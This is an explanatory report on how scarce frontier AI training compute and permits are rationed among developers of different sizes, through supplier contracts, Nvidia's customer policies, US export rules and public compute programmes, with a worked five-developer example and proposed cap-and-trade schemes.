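# Dividing scarce frontier AI training compute and licences among developers of unequal size

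## What is being divided, among whom, and why is it scarce?

Compute allocation is the division of a limited supply of computing power ("compute"), or of the legal right to use it, among the organisations that build AI models. Compute comes from specialised chips in large data centres. According to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), a guide by the research institute Epoch AI, leaders at most major AI companies have said publicly that they want more of these chips than they can get. Researchers have also discussed legal limits on compute as a way to slow or steer AI development. Whether chip supply or the law sets the limit, someone has to decide how much each developer gets. Developers range from companies that use the equivalent of more than a million top-end chips to start-ups and university groups with a tiny fraction of that.

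### Training, inference and FLOP

A frontier developer is a company or institute that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Training is the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the most compute-intensive part of AI development. Inference is the later stage, in which the developer runs the finished model to answer users' requests. Developers use the same fleets of chips for training, inference and research experiments.

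Training compute is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second. According to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), two publicly available models had taken more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train by April 2025. An Nvidia H100, the industry's standard reference chip, performs at best about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At that speed, one H100 would need about 3,000 years to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and a hundred thousand would need twelve days. Real runs fall well short of full speed, so a hundred thousand chips would more likely take about a month.

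A developer with too few chips cannot make up the shortfall by training for longer. With a thousand H100s, the same run would take about eight years, but leading chips stay in use for frontier training for a median of 3.9 years after release, according to Epoch AI. The chips also have to exchange results constantly, so developers usually put them in one place. A smaller allotment is still worth having, because performance improves predictably with compute. A developer that receives half of what it wanted can still train a model, but the model will be weaker than planned and possibly weaker than its rivals' models.

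### Physical shortage and legal limits

AI chips are physically scarce because a chain of firms must expand together to increase supply. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design AI chips, but a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates nearly all the leading ones. Three companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory that goes into each chip, and Epoch AI considers memory perhaps the tightest constraint on production in late 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together took more than 90% of that year's supply of both this memory and the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor. Power is also a constraint, because one chip draws around 1,000 watts and chips that cannot get electricity sit in warehouses.

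The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. But Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026). The comparison is rough because one figure measures computing power and the others measure dollars, but it suggests that demand from the largest buyers is growing faster than supply.

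The law can make training compute scarce even when chips are not. A government, or several governments by treaty, could cap the total training compute of all developers and issue permits to use stated amounts of it. A cap on the size of a single training run is different, because every developer may train up to it and there is no shared total to divide. Investment can eventually end a physical shortage, but new chip factories do not raise a fixed cap. If there is both a physical shortage and a cap, the tighter limit determines how much compute there is to divide.

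Many licences are not scarce. Everyone who passes the driving test can get a driving licence, however many others pass. A city that issues only 1,000 taxi licences makes them scarce and needs a way to choose among qualified drivers. The compute thresholds in recent AI rules resemble the driving test. The EU's AI Act places duties on the providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the AI Diffusion Framework, issued near the end of the Biden administration, used a threshold of 10²⁶. Neither rule limits how many models may cross its threshold. Kumar and Manning counted about 30 public models above 10²⁵ FLOP in April 2025 and forecast between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. A demanding standard may keep numbers low in practice if few developers can afford to meet it, but licensing one developer still doesn't prevent another from getting a licence, as it could if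 a regulator issued only ten.

### Who decides

The allocator, whoever divides the compute or the licences, can be one of four kinds of body. Governments allocate when they subsidise access, restrict exports or issue permits under a cap. Chip makers and cloud companies allocate when orders exceed stock. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and all of them except Meta are major cloud companies that rent part of it out. Laboratories could also agree on shares among themselves. Finally, a company's management has to divide its own compute among teams and purposes. Anthropic treats its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the split, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

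Some firms both allocate compute and claim it for themselves. Epoch AI estimates that Google holds roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute. Google rents some of this to outside developers, including Anthropic. An Epoch AI analyst's best guess is that Google's own laboratory, Google DeepMind, uses slightly under half of Google's compute. SpaceX, the parent company of the developer SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), has begun renting capacity to two of SpaceXAI's competitors, Anthropic and Google.

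### How unequal the developers are

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) provides the best public comparison of the largest developers. It estimates all the compute that each of five laboratories used in December 2025, in H100-equivalents (the number of H100s that would match the combined peak speed of the laboratory's chips).

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use (median estimate) | 90% interval |
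|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The intervals are wide because developers rarely disclose which chips they have. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), the source of these numbers, models them from power capacity, spending and press reports, with some guesswork. Given this uncertainty, DeepMind may well have had more than OpenAI. OpenAI told investors in April 2026 that it had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity in 2025 against Anthropic's 1.4 (Quartz, 2026). These figures should be treated with caution because both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, although the ratio is close to the one in the table.

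These totals cover all of each developer's compute, and training is only one use of it. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between inference and research and development in 2025. Tom's Hardware estimates that training, research and internal use made up at least 66% of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026. An allocator therefore has to decide early whether to divide total compute or training compute, since the same developer can look quite different on the two measures. The five laboratories together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, out of about 16 million in operation worldwide by Epoch AI's rough estimate, so most AI compute was not used for frontier work.

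Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to You. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026.

Public data on developers below the top five are sparse. Epoch AI has published spending breakdowns for only three companies, Anthropic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, because it lacks data on others. Revenue gives a crude idea of where a mid-sized developer stands. China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, so on average each of the six earns about a thirtieth of what each of the two American companies earns. Revenue is a poor proxy for compute, especially at firms with their own cloud business. It is also a poor guide to ability. In October 2026, Z.ai's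 best model matched the score that the leading closed models had reached only six or seven months earlier on Epoch AI's index of cyber capabilities.

At the H100's release price of $34,000, a start-up or university spending $34 million could buy 1,000 chips, with nothing left for buildings, networking or power. OpenAI's estimated fleet is about 1,700 times as large. The forum post *Musings on AI Companies of 2025-2026 (Jun 2025)* (2025) put the cost of a frontier training system of 100,000 then-current chips at $7–11 billion. It counted five companies worldwide that had such compute and were also pursuing general AI.

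### Need and size

An allocator relies heavily on what applicants report about their own need and size. The opportunities for misreporting differ between the two.

Need is the amount of compute that a developer could put to good use in the coming period. Only the developer knows the plans behind its forecast of that amount, and even an honest forecast can be wrong. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, but in the third quarter of 2026 customer demand exceeded what it had booked, so the company bought $5 billion of short-term compute at much higher prices, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). A developer can just as easily overestimate its need. If it leaves a fifth of its allotment idle, an outsider cannot easily tell whether it exaggerated its claim or guessed wrong.

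A developer's size is measured by present or past facts (revenue, chips, past use and ownership), which an auditor can in principle check against records. But the measures disagree, and a developer will favour the one that suits it. OpenAI and Anthropic are small by chips owned, because they rent almost everything they use, but they probably rank first and third by chips used. DeepMind has about 1.6 million H100-equivalents if the allocator counts only the laboratory, and about 5 million if it counts the whole company. Not every developer wants to look large. Grandfathering, which is free allocation according to past use or holdings, rewards a record of heavy use, but a set-aside, which reserves part of the supply for small or new applicants, gives developers a reason to appear small.

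### Five developers and 400 units

This report compares division rules on the same numbers, using five imaginary developers. Each submits a claim, which is the amount of training compute it asks for. The claims total 1,000 units, but only 400 units exist.

| Developer | Claim (units) | Share of all claims |
|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 50% |
| B | 250 | 25% |
| C | 150 | 15% |
| D | 80 | 8% |
| E | 20 | 2% |
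| Total | 1,000 | 100% |

A unit can stand for any fixed amount, such as 1,000 H100-equivalents for a month. The 400 units may be all the chips available or all the permits under a cap. We assume at first that the claims are honest and that each of the five developers has a different owner.

A wants more than the whole supply. C, D and E want 250 units between them, so an allocator could satisfy all three and still have 150 left for A and B, whose claims come to 750. E, the smallest applicant, wants a twentieth of the supply, so meeting its claim in full would take little from the others. The gap between A and E, 25 to 1, is much wider than the gap of roughly 3 to 1 between OpenAI and SpaceXAI in the estimates above, but far narrower than the gap between OpenAI and a start-up with a thousand chips.

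### What the allocator may want

No division of the 400 units is best for every purpose. An allocator that cares about output, meaning the most useful research and the most capable models, will send each unit wherever it adds most. That could favour A, if only very large runs produce the advances that matter, or D and E, if A would use its last hundred units on marginal experiments. Either way, the allocator has to know what each developer would do with more units, so it depends on reports of need.

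Concern for safety can support different allocations. Sastry and colleagues list both steering compute towards beneficial development and changing the overall pace of AI progress as policy options. An allocator concerned with safety might favour the developers with the best safeguards, whatever their size, or might prefer a small number of developers because they are easier to supervise. But Sastry and colleagues also warn that control over compute can concentrate power, and an allocator that gave nearly everything to A in order to supervise it more closely would run that risk.

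If the aim is competition, the number of developers who can train a model that rivals the best one matters most. Kumar and Manning calculate that if the largest run of the year takes half of all the training compute spent on released models, at most two developers can work at that scale, whereas at 5% there is room for twenty. That share has varied a good deal, from 46% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 15% for the largest model of 2022. Competition may therefore depend more on whether B and C each get enough for a serious run than on whether E gets its 20 units.

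Fairness is harder to define. Cutting every claim by the same percentage seems fair, but so does giving every developer the same amount, and a developer that paid for its own chips may think neither is fair.

Some allocators also care about who is ahead. The United States has restricted chip exports to China since 2022, and Kumar and Manning say the AI Diffusion Framework was meant to maintain the lead of the US and its allies. Other governments subsidise compute for developers outside the big technology companies, which tends to narrow leads. An allocator that needs the developers' consent, as it would under a voluntary agreement to slow down, may prefer to keep their ranking roughly unchanged, because a leader that expects to lose its lead has good reason to refuse.

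## How do chip makers and governments ration AI compute today?

Suppliers ration compute mostly through contract terms and private negotiation, and outsiders learn about it from press reports and leaks. Governments ration it through export licences, quotas and competitions for subsidised computer time, and they usually publish their rules. Some of these methods favour large developers, a few favour small ones, and several depend mainly on where the applicant is headquartered.

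### Long contracts and large deposits

The hourly price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose 60% in a year, according to the data firm SemiAnalysis, cited in Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*. Demand still exceeds supply at the higher price, so cloud companies also choose customers by length of commitment and creditworthiness. Earlier in the AI boom, a small company could rent a cluster from a provider such as Amazon Web Services without a multiyear commitment or a huge upfront fee. Providers now require multiyear contracts, often with as much as 30% paid in advance, and sometimes ask start-ups to find a guarantor.

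A 30% deposit is harder for a start-up to pay than for a large developer, even though both pay the same percentage. On a three-year contract worth $30 million, a start-up would have to find $9 million before it could use the chips. A large developer can pay its deposit out of revenue or borrow against that revenue. The start-up must also predict its needs three years ahead, even though it may not know whether it will have any customers. An investor at Gradient Ventures told the Wall Street Journal, in an article that Hindustan Times republished, that overbuying could bankrupt a start-up and underbuying could stunt its growth. Some companies hedge by contracting for more than they need.

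Small orders can be hard to place even when the customer has money. One start-up backed by the accelerator Y Combinator needed 120 chips for a two-month training run and couldn't find a suitable contract. Y Combinator responded by setting up a cluster for its own start-ups. Some venture capital firms reserve clusters and rent the capacity to companies they have invested in, or guarantee those companies' contracts. Radical Ventures tells compute providers about possible investments before it has decided to invest, so that capacity is available if the start-up needs it. These arrangements help small developers that have the right investors, but they also give investors a say in who gets compute, and start-ups without such backers have to compete for capacity with investors who reserve it in bulk.

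For some start-ups in India, delay has become a bigger problem than price. Rediff's *GPU Shortage Puts India's AI Startups In A Bind* (2026) reports that many receive free cloud credits on top of their funding, which makes compute affordable in the first year, but that chips take three to four months to arrive. Juspay, an established payments company that has spent heavily on AI infrastructure, was promised delivery in three to six months. It was in the same queue as younger firms, although it could better afford to pay early. Investors in India also say that a three-year commitment improves a company's chance of getting capacity.

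Large developers are short of compute too, but they can negotiate for whole data centres. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to lease more than 300 megawatts of capacity from SpaceX, in a deal worth up to $45 billion over several years. Its chief executive also asked Meta for capacity. Meta debated the request and declined for the time being, according to people familiar with the matter. Both companies compete with Anthropic, and no rule obliged either of them to sell.

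When a supplier fills orders as they arrive, the same orders can lead to very different divisions. If A came first among our five developers, it would take all 400 units and still want another 100. If A came last and B just before it, the other three would get their full claims of 20, 80 and 150 units, B would get 150 of the 250 it claimed, and A would get nothing. Neither result depends on what the developers would do with the compute. Deposits and long contracts make the first result more likely, because A can usually commit sooner.

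### How Nvidia chooses among customers

Nvidia sells chips to cloud companies, which rent them to developers. It can therefore influence how compute is divided among developers, both by choosing which clouds receive chips and by setting conditions on whom those clouds serve.

In July 2026, Nvidia introduced the AI Compute Partnership, a financing programme for cloud providers. *Nvidia offers AI startups compute now, payment later* (Stanciuc, 2026) described it as a way to open Nvidia's chips to start-ups that previously couldn't afford them. A new data centre costs billions of dollars, most of which the operator must spend before it has enough customers to reassure a lender. Nvidia guarantees the operator a minimum revenue by promising to pay for part of the capacity if nobody else rents it. In return, Nvidia receives a share of revenue above that minimum. Suppose the minimum were $100 million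 a year. If the operator earned $70 million, Nvidia would owe it up to $30 million. If the operator earned $150 million, Nvidia would take a percentage of the extra $50 million. Nvidia has not disclosed the percentages. Its commitments under these agreements, which typically last six years, came to $36 billion by 26 July, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash*.

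The Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia told some participating clouds they could lease the chips only to customers it approved. Nvidia also reportedly preferred to spread capacity over several smaller AI companies rather than let one large customer take most or all of a site. Some clouds objected that they should choose their own customers. According to the same report, Nvidia then put some deals on hold, partly because of those objections and partly because its own staff worried about antitrust scrutiny. Nvidia denied pausing the programme, and a spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that the new business model was "still in place and continues to evolve due to high demand". Both accounts can be true, since Nvidia could put some deals on hold while continuing the programme.

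The reported preference is one of the few cases in which a supplier deliberately favoured smaller developers. It would stop A from taking all 400 units in our example, but it wouldn't determine how much B, C, D and E each received. It also lets Nvidia decide which companies count as "smaller", and Nvidia has investments of its own to consider. The company had taken part in 129 venture capital deals in 2026 by 10 November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s Days as an Open Checkbook for the AI Economy Are Numbered*. There is no public evidence that Nvidia approved customers because it owned part of them, but a start-up that was refused would have no published criteria to appeal to.

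By autumn the company was shifting financial risk back to its partners. At a conference in Berlin in October, chief executive Jensen Huang told cloud companies that to get chips they would need upfront payments from their own customers. People who heard the talk said he added that he could give all the capacity to Elon Musk instead. Huang resigned in November. His interim successor, finance chief Colette Kress, had resisted some of the large deals, and Hindustan Times reports that start-ups expect a further pullback. If cloud companies require developers to pay upfront, the smallest developers will probably find it hardest to do so.

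Huang had also told his finance staff in August that Nvidia faced a glut of chip wafers and memory it had committed to buying. Compute can be scarce even when components are plentiful, because developers need finished data centres with power and financing. Several start-ups said that planned data centres arrived late or not at all. It is therefore hard to say how much of the 2026 shortage would disappear if Nvidia made more chips.

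### A quota on Chinese customers

Nvidia has also told its cloud partners that at least 51% of their services must go to non-Chinese firms, according to a Financial Times report described by Tom's Hardware. Nvidia has neither confirmed nor denied this. It reportedly gave the instruction verbally, applied it worldwide and exempted existing leases.

How much Chinese business such a quota allows depends on demand from non-Chinese customers. A cloud provider with 51 units of non-Chinese business can serve up to 49 units of Chinese business, but one that finds only 10 non-Chinese units can serve fewer than 10 Chinese ones, even if its other chips are idle. This matters in Southeast Asia, where Chinese technology groups are the biggest data centre clients. One Singapore-based group told the Financial Times that it was difficult to find enough other clients outside the United States.

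Chinese companies have ordered more than 6 million RTX Pro 5500s, a weaker Nvidia card that US rules allow them to buy. Nvidia can reportedly make at most 3 million in 2027. If it sent every card to China and filled the same percentage of each order, customers would receive about half of what they ordered. Tom's Hardware reports that partners might get only 5% to 10%. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent account for about half of the orders. The order totals are imprecise, and nobody outside the companies knows how many of these cards they need.

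### Huawei, Beijing and DeepSeek's 16,000 chips

Chinese developers also buy chips from domestic makers, chiefly Huawei. In remarks to his investors that leaked in July 2026, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said he needed 200,000 of Huawei's 950-series chips to train a frontier model, but Huawei could give him only 16,000, or 8%, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*. He expected the shortage to last at least three years.

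Huawei's expected capacity for the year was 750,000 chips for all Chinese AI companies, so DeepSeek's 16,000 would be about 2% of the total. If Huawei had offered every customer 8% of the chips that customer needed, their combined need would have been more than 9 million chips. Tom's Hardware puts Chinese demand for AI chips from all suppliers at well over 5 million in 2026, and supply at up to 3.5 million. DeepSeek may therefore have been offered a smaller share of what it needed than other customers were. This inference is rough because Liang described a need, not necessarily a formal order, and the figures may cover different chips. Tom's Hardware also expects Huawei to make 1.6 million chips in 2026, more than twice the 750,000 in Transformer's account.

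Huawei has not made public how it divides its output. It might favour early orders, long-standing customers, state projects or buyers of its other products, and Liang's account fits any of these. DeepSeek is well known for its models but still got far fewer chips than it wanted.

Beijing's role is clearer for imports. About 600,000 Nvidia H200s, which are more powerful than the export-compliant cards, were reportedly in storage in Hong Kong in November 2026 while the Chinese government withheld approval for large shipments. Some big internet companies had received relatively small quantities, and other H200s came in through intermediaries. A server with eight H200s cost more than $900,000 in China at the end of October, about three times the price a year earlier. A small developer without approval or a good intermediary has to pay about that price or go without.

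### The AI Diffusion Rule

The most detailed attempt to ration AI chips between countries was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control agency of the US Department of Commerce, wrote it to limit the diversion of chips to China and the spread of very large data centres outside close US allies. BIS never enforced the rule, but its design shows how quotas by country, company and order size can be combined.

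The rule divided the world into three groups. The United States and 18 allies and partners, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, could generally obtain advanced chips without a licence if the buyers certified that they would follow certain conditions. The existing strict controls stayed in place for China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo, and for Macau. The quotas applied to a middle group made up of all other countries, including India, Brazil, Poland and Saudi Arabia. A company's group depended on where its ultimate parent was headquartered as well as on where the chips were located, so a Chinese company could not escape the controls by opening a subsidiary in Japan.

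BIS measured the quotas in total processing performance (TPP), a unit of chip speed used in US export law. An H100 chip counts for roughly 15,800 TPP. A buyer in the middle group could obtain chips through up to four routes.

The low-volume exception let exporters fill small orders without a licence, though they had to notify BIS. Faegre Drinker (2025) gives the limit as 26.9 million TPP, or about 1,700 H100s, per calendar year for each final recipient. Every eligible buyer had the same limit, whatever its size or country. The start-up or university with 1,000 chips described earlier would have fitted within it, and so avoided competing with larger buyers for licences. In the rule, BIS described these quantities as "well below the amount necessary to train the most advanced AI models".

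Larger orders needed a licence and counted towards a country cap. Each middle-group country had a cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or roughly 50,000 high-end chips, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. BIS would normally approve applications until the country reached its cap and normally deny them afterwards. A government could double the cap to about 100,000 chips by signing an arrangement with the United States on export controls, energy and technology security, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

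ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* noted that the basic cap was the same for every country. The cap ignored population, economic size and existing AI industry, so it treated developers unequally. The only serious developer in a small country could have had 50,000 chips to itself, while dozens in India would have had to share the same number. BIS counted approvals against each country's cap as it granted them, so a company that applied early for 40,000 chips could leave only 10,000 for everyone else there.

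The third route was for companies that wanted to build large data centres in the middle group of countries. A company could apply to become a "national validated end user", which required strict security and a government-to-government arrangement with the United States. It could then buy the equivalent of up to 320,000 advanced chips over two years, according to Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains that the company's allocation didn't count against the country's cap, so it didn't reduce the number of chips available to other buyers there.

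The fourth route, "universal validated end user" status, was open only to companies headquartered in the United States or the 18 allied countries. It let a company build data centres in most of the world under a single authorisation, but limited where it could place the advanced AI computing power it owned. No more than 25% of the total could be outside the United States and those allies, and no more than 7% could be in any one country outside that group. US companies also had to keep at least half of their total in the United States. Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND pointed out in ChinaTalk's *AI Diffusion Export Controls* that this could help the largest cloud companies, which had previously needed a licence for every shipment to some countries.

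These percentages favoured larger companies. Google has roughly 5 million H100-equivalents, so 7% would be 350,000 in one country, seven times the basic country cap. A cloud company with 10,000 chips could have placed 700 in one country, less than half of what the low-volume exception allowed any buyer in a year. Because the limits counted chips a company owned, developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their compute, would have gained little from their own validation and would have relied on their cloud providers.

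BIS also required every validated company, whatever its size, to account for its chips twice a year, hire an accredited outside body to certify its security annually, vet its staff, and either guard its sites around the clock or install intrusion detection with a 15-minute response time. A company building ten data centres could spread much of the administrative work across them, but one with a single small site would usually have found the low-volume exception more attractive.

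A country cap can leave chips unallocated even when developers want more. In our example, let one unit stand for 1,000 H100s, and suppose that each of the five developers is the only buyer in a different middle-group country. With a cap of 50 units per country, A, B, C and D would receive 50 each, less than they wanted, and E would receive its full 20. The other 180 of the 400 units would remain unallocated. The equal-awards rule would give the remainder to developers with unmet claims, but the Diffusion Rule didn't pass one country's unused allowance to another. If all five developers were in the same country, they would share 50 units, mostly according to who applied first.

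The rule also barred validated companies from training closed models above 10²⁶ FLOP outside the allied group without further authorisation. BIS said the framework would still let countries in the middle group develop models short of the frontier. The quotas were therefore meant to keep the largest training runs in a few countries, and a developer in the middle group could receive many chips but not be allowed to use them for such a run.

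On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the new requirements would have stifled American innovation. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* noted at the time that the agency had promised a replacement but given no date. BIS did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026. No country reached its cap under an enforced rule, so we don't know whether companies would have rushed to apply early or whether governments would have signed arrangements to raise their caps.

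### Export rules after the Diffusion Rule

US export controls continued without the country caps. The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) reports that, before November 2026, exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries. They also needed one to send the chips anywhere in the world if the recipient was headquartered in China or another embargoed country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided each application individually.

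Until January 2026, BIS presumed that it would deny licences to sell chips such as the H200 to China. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it now considers applications for the H200 and chips of similar or lower performance case by case. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States, according to JD Supra. A laboratory in the United States must first test samples of the chips. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains that exporters must certify that US supply is sufficient and provide information on remote users from certain countries. The day after BIS announced the change, the president proclaimed a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips, as Mayer Brown (2026) reported.

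The 50% limit gives American customers priority without setting a fixed number for China. If customers in the United States have received a million H200s, exporters can send up to 500,000 to China and Macau. If American customers switch from H200s to newer chips, the Chinese limit stops growing. The limit applies to total shipments of the product, so it doesn't guarantee a small Chinese developer any chips. Beijing's approvals determine how many of the licensed chips enter the country, and the shipments held in Hong Kong suggest that by late 2026 these approvals were the tighter constraint.

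A further rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, covers rented compute. Earlier controls focused on where chips went and who owned them, which left Chinese developers free to rent chips in other countries. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than 12 million TPP to a company headquartered in an embargoed country or Macau, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). This threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s. The count includes linked data centres, so a provider can't avoid the threshold by splitting one customer's compute between them. The rule also takes the customer's ultimate parent into account.

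Small users, such as a Chinese start-up renting 200 H100s, can stay below the threshold. By contrast, Moonshot, a Chinese developer, had reportedly discussed renting clusters of 8,000 or more newer chips in Europe. BIS will review applications case by case, so crossing the threshold does not automatically mean refusal. But a data-centre operator that doesn't want to apply has a reason to keep each Chinese customer's rental below the threshold or to serve no Chinese customers.

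Exporters also need licences to ship to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters don't need a licence for qualifying recipients with a US-headquartered parent, provided they report the transactions. The advantage comes from nationality rather than size, so an American cloud company can keep receiving chips in Malaysia without a licence while a much smaller Malaysian competitor has to wait for one.

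The same rule abolished the Diffusion Rule's low-volume exception and its validated end-user programme for data centres, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Small buyers lost an exemption that BIS had never used as part of an enforced quota. Current US policy has no country cap like the Diffusion Rule's. It relies on individual licences, the ratio for H200s and the threshold for rented compute, so applicants find it harder to predict how much they will receive.

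### Public computer time

Governments also divide compute that they own or pay for. Their programmes generally have much less compute than the leading developers, but governments have to state who may apply. Europe, India and South Korea have taken three different approaches to applicants' size.

EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing body, sorts industrial applicants to its AI Factories by the size of the request. Its 2025 calls offered start-ups and small firms free computing time for innovation projects. They could apply for an introductory allotment or for a "fast lane" of up to 50,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour), with a decision within days. Larger requests went through a fuller review, so small applicants do not compete directly with very large projects. But 50,000 GPU-hours is only enough to run about 70 chips for a month, while a training run of 10²⁶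 FLOP on 100,000 H100s for a month takes about 72 million GPU-hours.

The IndiaAI Mission combines a broad subsidy with a few large awards. The government pays up to 40% of eligible users' compute costs but does not guarantee them a particular number of chips. It also selects developers to build Indian foundation models. In April 2025 it chose the start-up Sarvam AI first, from 67 proposals, and granted it 4,096 H100s for six months. At realistic speeds, those chips would provide about a quarter of the compute for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Dividing them equally among 67 applicants would have given each about 61, too few to build the kind of model the government wanted.

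South Korea ran its sovereign-model competition as a series of eliminations. Fifteen groups applied, and in August 2025 the government chose five, led by Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, LG AI Research, NC AI and the start-up Upstage. Large companies were eligible, and Naver Cloud and SK Telecom also supplied chips to the programme. In January 2026 the government eliminated Naver Cloud and NC AI but kept Upstage. A small developer could therefore outlast a much larger one, but it first had to win one of the five places. The programme did not offer losing applicants a smaller allotment.

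The programmes also differ in how the allocator gets compute back. EuroHPC and IndiaAI made grants for fixed periods, so a developer couldn't hold its chips indefinitely, but it could leave them idle until the grant ended. South Korea's reviews could end a developer's support before the programme was over. But because the reviews assessed the models, a developer that used its chips wastefully could still keep them if its model scored well.

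## What caps and licences have been proposed, and what would each developer get?

Chip makers and governments ration compute today without limiting how much of it developers may use for training in total. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for "pacing" AI. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier AI capabilities by law or agreement. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, calls the term vague, and the published proposals vary widely. Some cap compute or restrict what developers may do with it, while others make developers wait or ask for permission. Few specify how much compute each developer should receive, but most imply an answer.

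### Tradable permits with a risk weight

In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, a World Economic Forum article, Christoph proposes a cap on the combined compute of all high-stakes training runs. A regulator would use compute thresholds and other signs of capability to decide which runs count, and would set the total for a given period. Developers would need permits for their runs and could trade those permits with one another. Random audits and escalating penalties would discourage cheating.

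The number of permits a developer needed would also depend on risk. Independent evaluators would assess its safeguards, and their findings would help set a multiplier on the permits required per unit of compute. Christoph gives no values, but if a developer with strong safeguards needed 0.8 permits per unit, 100 permits would cover 125 units. If one with weak safeguards needed 1.25, the same 100 permits would cover 80. If all five developers in our example needed only 0.8, 400 permits would cover 500 units, so a regulator that wanted to hold compute at 400 units would have to issue fewer permits as safeguards improved.

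Large developers would find it easier to earn a low multiplier. Suppose A runs 200 units and E runs 8. Cutting the multiplier from 1 to 0.8 saves A 40 permits and E only 1.6. If the safeguards and evaluations cost both developers the same, A saves 25 times as many permits for the same spending. E might avoid this problem because its runs are too small to count as high-stakes. D would be worse off than E if its runs were just large enough to need permits.

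Christoph doesn't say how many permits the government would initially sell, or whether existing developers would receive the rest free. He presumably expects it to sell at least some, because he suggests spending the revenue from permit auctions on audits and evaluation infrastructure in countries that lack them. If the government auctioned every permit at $10 million each, A would pay $2 billion for its 200 and E would pay $80 million for its 8. Free allocation would save them those sums. An auction would at least charge newcomers and existing developers the same price, though a newcomer would have to find the money before it had a model to sell.

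A state could keep all the permits at first instead of allocating them to developers, then sell them and pass the proceeds on to the public. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) includes state-issued compute permits in its survey of ways to spread the gains from AI more widely.

### Allowances for serving users

*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) is one of the few proposals to include a formula for how much compute each company would get, but it caps inference, not training. Bornstein and Bedi fear that a blanket cap on compute for development would be "harsh, unrealistic, and detrimental to state-of-the-art research". Their system is not a pacing proposal, because they want to cut AI's energy use and help academics and smaller companies.

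Every company above a certain level of compute use would receive a free annual allowance of power for inference:

allowance = output × industry benchmark × company factor

Output is the inference computing the company does, measured in FLOP. Bornstein and Bedi point to the EU's carbon market, which uses a two-year rolling average of output. The benchmark is the power the regulator thinks a company should need for each FLOP. The company factor is normally 1, but the regulator could raise it for a company that uses clean energy or lower it for one that has broken the rules or behaved monopolistically. Companies could sell spare allowances or save them for later years.

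Suppose the claims in our example were the amounts of inference the five developers did last year, the benchmark was 0.9 units of power per unit of compute, and every company factor was 1. A would receive 450 units of power. If it needed one unit of power per unit of compute, it would be 50 short of what it used last year, and would have to buy allowances, become more efficient or serve fewer users. E would receive 18. If it needed only 0.75 units of power per unit of compute, it could do the same work as last year with 15 and sell the other 3, which would cover only a small part of A's shortfall.

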